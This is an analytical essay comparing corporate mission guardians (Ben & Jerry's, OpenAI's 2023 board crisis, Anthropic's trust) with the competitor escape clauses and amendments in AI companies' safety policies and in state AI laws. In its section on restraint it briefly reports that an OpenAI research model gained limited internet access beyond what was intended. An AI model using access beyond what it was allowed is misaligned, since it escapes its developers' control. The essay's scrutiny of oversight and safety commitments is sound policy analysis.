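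The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who directed the staff.

For two decades, longer than either OpenAI or Anthropic has existed, the two sides settled their disputes in private. The board says its objections stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. Guardians whom the owner couldn't remove could therefore bargain with it.

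The open conflict began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The board wanted to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, but Israeli law barred Zinger from refusing to sell there while selling in Israel. The chief executive also promised that the brand would stay in Israel under another arrangement, but the board publicly disowned that promise. Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever shares, and Zinger sued.

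In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, whose licence the board had tried to end. It gave him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the West Bank, under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name, so he no longer needed a licence. The board sued Unilever, and they settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them.

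The settlement resembled an escape clause with compensation, because Unilever had overridden the board and then promised at least $25 million to causes the board supported. Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024, less than two years after the settlement, the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and silencing its statements about Israel.

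Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. This disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees. The directors called this a purge and Unilever called it a lawful application of the rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

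In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) explains that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The independent directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules.

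Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its foundation. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports co-founder Ben Cohen's claim that the company had added the directors improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

The dispute was still in court in December 2026. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) reports that the foundation plans to close by the end of the year because Magnum cut its funding, though Magnum disputes this account. The brand's sales have grown 9 percent this year, and it still runs social campaigns, including one to support refugees in Britain. Magnum can therefore say the mission continues, while Cohen says Magnum's only mission is profit.

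### Too much protection or too little

Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors had too much independence. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws the opposite lesson, that the law leaves a subsidiary with a social purpose exposed to a parent company with other aims. It proposes giving the parent duties similar to those of a trustee.

The events since 2024 support this second reading at least as well as the first. Ben & Jerry's had no official kill switch, but Magnum removed all the independent directors from the board within weeks by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reply that the courts may yet reject this move, and that everyone treated the directors as unremovable for more than four years. Even so, the guardians' protection depended on a merger agreement that they couldn't fully enforce in court.

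How far the directors damaged their own cause is also debatable. The result is better compared with what would have happened if the board had kept quiet than with the end to sales that the board wanted, which is the comparison Fried and Reiter make. If the board had kept quiet, Zinger would probably have gone on selling the ice cream under licence, so customers in the West Bank would have noticed little difference. The board's larger losses were its seats and the foundation's funding, but it had also won payments for Palestinian farmers, which would count against those losses if Unilever and Magnum make them in full.

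Fried and Reiter also argue that the board had strayed from its mandate, because the company's historical mission concerned things like sustainability and charity, and its articles described the mission as "nonpartisan". If they are right, drafters could define the mandate more narrowly and let a court enforce it. That would restrain guardians who stray from the mission without giving investors the power to remove those who follow it. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

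### OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had complete legal control of the business. Microsoft owned 49 percent of the for-profit subsidiary but had no seat on the board. OpenAI had warned investors in writing that the mission came before profit and that they should view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to press reports, some directors also thought he was releasing products too quickly to be safe. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, resigned in protest. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

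Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. One executive told the directors that their duty could not include letting the company collapse, and a director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. On 19 November the board appointed another interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped dismiss Altman. The board reinstated Altman, and only one of the four directors who had voted to remove him kept a seat.

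Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI as at Ben & Jerry's. OpenAI's directors nearly destroyed their investors' stake, yet Altman stayed and most of the directors left. Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the company's most safety-minded researchers, later left to start rival companies.

But a kill switch would probably have ended the same way. If investors had been able to remove the directors, they would presumably have done so that weekend and brought Altman back. The employees forced the same result without any legal power, because the company was worth little without them and Microsoft had offered them jobs. A kill switch could have changed the outcome only by deterring the directors from firing Altman. He would still have been in charge, but the safety-minded directors might have kept their seats and some influence over him.

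The link to the researchers' departures is also uncertain. Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so they did not leave simply because the board lost. And if the directors dismissed Altman mainly for dishonesty or personal reasons, which Fried and Reiter accept is possible, the episode is weaker evidence of what happens when guardians pursue safety.

### How much three companies can prove

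Anthropic is the third company in Fried and Reiter's sample and the only one with a kill switch. It has had no public crisis. Fried and Reiter list several possible reasons, including the company's youth and the particular people involved, but say they don't know which is right.

Ben & Jerry's guardians lasted about 21 years before their open conflict with Unilever, and OpenAI's lasted nearly five years after it took on investors. That makes two breakdowns in about 26 years, a rough rate of 8 percent a year. At that rate, a company would have about a three in four chance of getting through its first three and a half years without a breakdown. Anthropic's trust, created in 2023, has had none so far, but one would expect that even if the kill switch made no difference.

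The founders' new voting shares have probably made it harder for outside investors to remove Anthropic's mission guardians, so a future without conflict at the company won't be a clean test of guardians whom investors can remove.

Unilever's losses are hard to attribute too. Fried and Reiter report that its shares lost almost $10 billion in a very short period around the Israel announcement, and Gioino gives a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever also published disappointing results that July, and the news story that Fried and Reiter cite for the initial fall attributed it to rising commodity prices. According to Gioino, the states' pension funds sold shares worth almost $1 billion in total, which was less than 1 percent of a company worth about $150 billion. The announcement came on 19 July and the news story on 22 July, so comparing Unilever's daily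 share prices with those of similar companies might separate the two causes, but Fried and Reiter don't attempt this.

The spin-off is similarly ambiguous. Fried and Reiter say only that Unilever may have wanted, in part, to escape the board. Unilever spun off all its ice cream brands, including Magnum, which sells more than Ben & Jerry's, and described the separation as a way to win back shareholders' confidence. It also kept a 19.9 percent stake in the new company (Reuters, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, 2026), so it would still bear some of the loss if the board caused trouble again.

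Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove. Gioino points out that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their new companies mission guardians. This fits the prediction, but the two founders didn't adopt removable guardians either, so a kill switch may not be enough to attract founders.

### What a guardian loses by backing off

If removable guardians do last longer, it may be because they give way whenever it matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will face ten minor safety decisions and one major one, which comes halfway through. Each minor decision is worth 2 to the public and costs investors little, while the major one costs them a great deal.

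A removable guardian wins every minor decision but gives way on the major one, so it protects a total of 20. An unremovable guardian wins the first five minor decisions and then insists on the major one. If it succeeds, it also wins the last five minor decisions. If the owner or the staff find a way around it, as they did at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, it loses the major decision and the last five minor ones.

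| Unremovable guardian's chance of winning the major decision | Value protected if the major decision is worth 10 | Value protected if it is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 15.5 |
| 10% | 12 | 21 |
| 50% | 20 | 65 |

To do better than the removable guardian, the unremovable one needs more than a 50 percent chance of success when the major decision is worth 10, but only about a 9 percent chance when it is worth 100. The case for a kill switch is therefore stronger at an ice cream company, whose mission consists of many modest causes, than at an AI company that may have to give up a very profitable model to prevent a disaster.

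Fried and Reiter expect investors to leave guardians alone when humanity is really at risk, so they would dispute the assumption that a removable guardian always backs off on the major decision. If investors accept the decision 20 percent of the time, the removable guardian protects 40 on average, and the unremovable one needs a 27 percent chance of success to match it. The disagreement is about how investors would behave when a safeguard was vital but very expensive. Neither Ben & Jerry's nor OpenAI offers evidence on this, since their investors had no such vote.

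### Foundation-owned companies

Some companies have fared better with guardians they could not remove. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose directors choose their own successors, appoints a majority of the board of Novo Nordisk, a Danish drugmaker that also has public investors. Other successful Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, have similar owners. In the United States, a charitable trust that supports a school holds about 80 percent of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey.

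These examples show that investors will put money into a company whose guardians they can't remove. Fried and Reiter answer that the guardians in these companies have little reason to quarrel with investors. Novo Nordisk's foundation exists to give the company a stable base and to fund medical research and other good causes, and it needs the company to be profitable to fund them. Fried and Reiter quote the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who find that Novo Nordisk maximises its cash flow much as its competitors do. Danish law also makes directors liable for losses they cause the company intentionally or negligently. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, have to disregard profit on safety questions.

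This answer is persuasive, but it narrows Fried and Reiter's argument. If unremovable guardians cause no crisis when mission and profit align, their permanence alone cannot explain what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. The conflict between mission and profit matters at least as much, and a kill switch leaves that conflict in place while making investors more likely to win it.

A company's long survival would be weak evidence that foundation ownership protects its mission. A controlling foundation deters takeover bids, so its company is less likely to be acquired whether or not it serves the public. Founders may also be more likely to create foundations for businesses that are already thriving. A useful test would be to find foundations that repeatedly made their companies give up profitable business for a public purpose, then check whether investors stayed and the foundations kept control.

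## Escape clauses in AI companies' safety policies

Mission guardians can choose a company's directors, but the company's safety policy has a more direct effect on whether it holds back a dangerous model. The board can ordinarily rewrite that policy without a shareholder vote, so it is the easiest of the company's commitments to loosen.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, as Anthropic noted when it rewrote its policy (Anthropic, 2026). All three companies eventually included some allowance in case rivals were careless.

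### Anthropic's promise to pause

The original policy set AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. For example, a model that could help people with modest resources make a biological weapon would need the third level, ASL-3, which includes filters on what users can ask and protection against theft of the model.

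The first version of Anthropic's safety policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an emergency, for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to prevent it. Anthropic promised to consult governments first and to publish its reasons as far as possible. This exception was close to a derogation, though the governments consulted would have had no power to block its use.

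Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, had a competitor exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would then add little to the total risk. It would also have to acknowledge the total risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. These conditions would do little to deter Anthropic from using the exception, since regulation would also restrain its competitors.

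The policy had a separate provision for delayed safeguards. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic couldn't provide them immediately, it would use interim measures that gave the same assurance, or withdraw the model if it had no such measures. This was the provision most like a trade escape clause, because the original requirement stayed in force and the company had to return to it.

The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto, and Anthropic used this route most. In 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed several lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days after a three-month deadline and others that left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility, and the new version extended the testing interval to six months. The change seems reasonable, since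 three days hardly matter, rushed tests can be worse than late ones, and Anthropic reported the lapses itself. A sceptic would still call it relabelling, because the same delay would now count as compliance.

A change in May 2025 is harder to assess. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand, the same month Anthropic first activated ASL-3. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's controls, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. That may be right, but because of the timing, outsiders can't tell whether the stricter standard would have delayed a release.

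### How version 3.0 replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced that commitment with two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the other sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do.

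Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the industry differ most for the most powerful models. It recommends that, once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, every developer make a strong argument that even users backed by a major state couldn't cause a catastrophe with its models. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep complete records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish reports on the risks. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

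Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. For example, its models did well enough on quick tests of biological knowledge that it could no longer argue the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. Governments had also been slow to act. Some safeguards at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the highest standard of security as "currently not possible".

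Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It rightly said this would undermine the policy's intent. The policy would have had no depth, even with perfect compliance.

The policy's introduction gives another reason for the change: if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. But Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen". The policy's escape clause, the competitor exception, already covered that situation, so Anthropic had not met the condition for using it in February 2026. Instead, it amended the policy, which it could do without meeting any condition. Governments do something similar in trade when they choose antidumping duties over the stricter safeguard procedure.

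### The appendix on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and is the version now in force. The promise to delay has been reduced to two duties in its Appendix A. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
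- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Under Appendix A, Anthropic is free to proceed unless it is clearly ahead or its competitors are all careful. It has therefore promised no delay if it is level with one careless rival, which is the situation it said it was preparing for. An ordinary competitor exception instead begins with a duty and excuses the company when a rival is careless.

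This reverses the burden of proof. Under the WTO's escape clause, a government that can't prove injury must keep its tariff promise. Under Appendix A, the promise applies only after Anthropic has found the evidence. Suppose four rivals are close to building a highly capable model. Each has an 80 percent chance of having adequate safeguards, independently of the others, and for each one that does, Anthropic has a 50 percent chance of obtaining strong evidence of it. All four will have adequate safeguards 41 percent of the time, but Anthropic will have strong evidence of this only 2.6 percent of the time. Under the 2024 exception, a lack of evidence about rivals would have left Anthropic's safeguards in place. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

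The current policy has a better check on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve Anthropic's reports on its models' risks by themselves. But if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on that argument, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and can refuse.

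This check has two gaps. First, Anthropic's staff decide whether the argument about rivals played a major role. Second, the board can delete the requirement after consulting the trustees but without their consent, although the trustees elect most of the board. Anthropic must publish an amended policy by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

Not every amendment has loosened the policy. Version 3.2, adopted in April 2026, gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

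### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic also writes the definition the appendix depends on, and revised it twice in the five months after version 3.0. In February, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant progress in what AI can do, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not meet the threshold.

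The July revision dealt with a harder case. Suppose AI progress would have fallen from 10 units a year to 5, perhaps because computing power was growing more slowly, but AI's help with research kept it at 10. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided this wouldn't cross the threshold, because it wants to detect AI improving itself at an ever faster rate, and a steady pace gives little reason to expect that.

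The reasoning is plausible, but the revision took effect a week before 15 July, the date that Anthropic's next risk report covered. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied an unredacted version of the report. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the private figures implied AI progress at 1.97 times the earlier pace, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The evidence can't settle a difference that small, so whoever makes the judgement effectively decides whether the duties apply.

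On 9 November Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to meet the threshold. The next day it told prospective investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the first statement is about a single model and the second is about the company's rate of progress. Relying on forecasts also lets Anthropic act before the danger arrives. But Anthropic had redacted some of its forecasts from what METR could publish, so outsiders couldn't check the judgement.

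The determination may bring Anthropic closer to triggering the first duty in Appendix A, which covers models it "will imminently develop". But that duty applies only if there is also clear evidence of a lead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models speed up its research, which would suggest that it isn't safely ahead. Anthropic told investors it was still working out what meeting the threshold implied. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of the determination from a filing meant for investors.

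### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI added a competitor exception to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for the same kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

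A company that uses the clause must keep stronger safeguards than the rival it is responding to. This prevents a race in which each company undercuts the last, but it still allows every company to fall almost to the level of the least careful one. The condition on overall risk also allows small increases to add up. Suppose that a rival's model creates a 10 percent annual chance of severe harm, and OpenAI relaxes a safeguard, which adds half a percentage point. If four other companies do the same, the chance rises to 12.5 percent, although each of the five considers its own contribution too small to matter.

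OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety rules in August 2026. By November it had introduced safety cases, which are arguments backed by evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It is unclear whether the competitor exception carries over. If it does, its effect will depend largely on whether a safety case may cite a rival's carelessness as evidence. Such evidence could show that a model is no more dangerous than its competitors, but the model could still be very dangerous.

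Google DeepMind's escape clause is the loosest. The February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework says that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one developer adopts them. It presents these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. The company can use this clause without any particular rival having acted, and it did not promise to announce when it does.

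| | Anthropic, 2024 exception | Anthropic, current appendix | OpenAI, 2025 clause | Google DeepMind, 2025 clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fair: a rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Weak: no duty to delay unless Anthropic is clearly ahead or all rivals are careful | Good: a rival's high-risk model lacks comparable safeguards | Weak: other developers don't follow similar rules |
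| Proof | None specified | Bad: Anthropic needs evidence before the duty applies | Fair: OpenAI must confirm the facts and support its claim to be safer | None |
| Notice | Public acknowledgement, with no date | None when a duty lapses, though risk reports appear every three to six months | Public acknowledgement, with no advance period | None |
| Price | Lobbying for regulation | None | None, though safeguards must stay above the rival's | None |
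| Duration | No limit | The first duty ends when the lead does | No limit | No limit |
| Judge | Anthropic | Anthropic, but the trust must approve some decisions | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |

OpenAI's clause is the best drafted of the four, but like the others, it is self-judging, as the security exceptions in treaties are. It also has no end date. If the careless rival fixed its safeguards a month later, OpenAI would not have to restore its own.

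### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens. But he argued that Anthropic had never really done so, because it could always revise the policy, which had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

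Critics answer that Anthropic had encouraged people to treat its policy as a commitment. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one reader recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment and invited him to hold the company to it. Another noted that Karnofsky had written a report in favour of if-then commitments, which are promises to adopt a safeguard if a model reaches a certain capability.

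The critics can rely on public text instead of one reader's memory of private conversations, which would be weak evidence by itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) used the same words about a public commitment, which version 2.2 repeated in its opening sentence. Someone who read that sentence would reasonably have expected a pause, and would have learned only from the footnotes and the amendment procedure that the board could cancel it.

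Defenders of the change are right that the policy's text allowed it and that one company probably couldn't have met the highest standards. They can also point out that Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it had already built. It gave up only the promise about more dangerous models, and did so openly before building any such models. The change would have looked much worse if Anthropic had waited until the promise was about to delay a valuable model.

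Like Anthropic, the Baltic states acted early, leaving the landmine treaty before any war had reached them. But a promise offers little protection if a company drops it once it foresees having to keep it, even if the company is honest about doing so. Anthropic could have left the pause in place and relied on its competitor exception if a careless rival appeared. It might reply that it could not have gathered enough evidence in time, but that would have been a reason to improve the escape clause, perhaps with a lower standard of proof and an outside judge, rather than to remove the rule, as Anthropic did.

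The critics' best argument is that people relied on the pause promise. Someone who joined Anthropic because of it can resign, but can't take back the years of work that helped the company reach the frontier. A treaty partner that has planned around a promise usually gets some months' notice and sometimes compensation, while people who relied on Anthropic got an explanation published on the day of the change.

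Version 3.0 was an amendment rather than an escape, because nothing in it suspends the promise to pause temporarily or restores it later. But it had the same effect on that promise as an exit clause, since the company ended its own obligation permanently and without anyone else's agreement. The treaties discussed earlier rarely let a party do this by amendment, because amending them requires other parties' agreement, and a party that can't get it must leave. When only one party has made a promise and that party also controls how it can be amended, amending the promise is almost the same as leaving it.

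### Restraint that no clause required

Both companies nevertheless held back in the autumn of 2026. According to its own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended.

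OpenAI's 2025 framework did not require the training pause, because it called for a halt to development only at its highest level of risk and had no rule for a model that unexpectedly got online. Shelving the release was closer to following a rule, because OpenAI cited a standard that the model had failed. But OpenAI had set that standard and run the tests itself, and it could have changed either.

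Anthropic followed on 30 November by delaying the start of training for its next model. The delay will last at least six weeks, and chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend it if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The company also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

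Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls these steps voluntary and unilateral, so Anthropic evidently doesn't think Appendix A required them. The policy does allow them, because since April it has included a statement that Anthropic may pause even when the appendix doesn't apply. A month before the announcement, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company wouldn't slow down by itself, so on this occasion it did more than a close reader of its documents had expected.

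*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of its length. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement. The estimate also excludes the benefit of having time to develop new protections, which was Anthropic's stated reason for the delay, and six weeks of security work may be worth more than three days of slower progress.

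In a second experiment, which may matter more, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop later ones. Lifland's group predicts that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent confirmation. Unlike the competitor clauses, the waiting period has a definite trigger and length, but Anthropic has only called it an experiment.

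*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter, or valued the lower risk of a damaging accident. Either way, the episode doesn't show what the company would do if restraint were very expensive.

These decisions show that a company can be careful despite a weak safety policy, but they are less useful as a guide to its future conduct. When a written rule requires a pause, employees and outsiders can object if the company resumes work before meeting the conditions. A company that paused voluntarily can resume whenever it likes without breaking a promise. Amodei hopes to formalise the new steps over time. If he does so only through the Responsible Scaling Policy, the board will be able to remove them as it removed the pause.

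### What state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

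The laws require a form of notice, but it can come after the change. When a treaty requires advance notice, the other members have time to bargain before a withdrawal takes effect. A developer, however, can relax a safeguard, release a model and publish its reasons weeks later. In February, Anthropic explained version 3.0 of its safety policy on the day it took effect, which is sooner than the laws require.

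The laws also don't fine a company for weakening its framework, as long as it properly publishes the new version. They fine it only for failing to publish the framework or to follow it. Breaking a rule therefore costs more than rewriting it, so a company that expects to miss its own standard has a reason to lower the standard first. Even the fine for a breach, a million dollars, is small. Anthropic will pay its suppliers that much roughly every seven and a half minutes in the year after September 2026.

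These duties may not even cover the policies that the public knows. Anthropic meets the legal requirements through separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Anthropic could therefore drop any commitment that appears only in the voluntary policy without having to justify the change to California. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which could apply to either document, but Anthropic could still abandon a voluntary rule as long as it didn't claim to be following it.

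Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked only criticism. The laws now require it to follow its published framework until it changes that framework, and an attorney general can sue if it doesn't, without owning shares in the company. Legislators could add the missing notice and cost by requiring a developer to publish any weaker rule several months before relying on it and to pay for an outside review in the meantime. Amodei has proposed letting the government block training or release when a model poses an unacceptable risk. A regulator with that power could stop a dangerous release even after the company had lawfully rewritten its rules.
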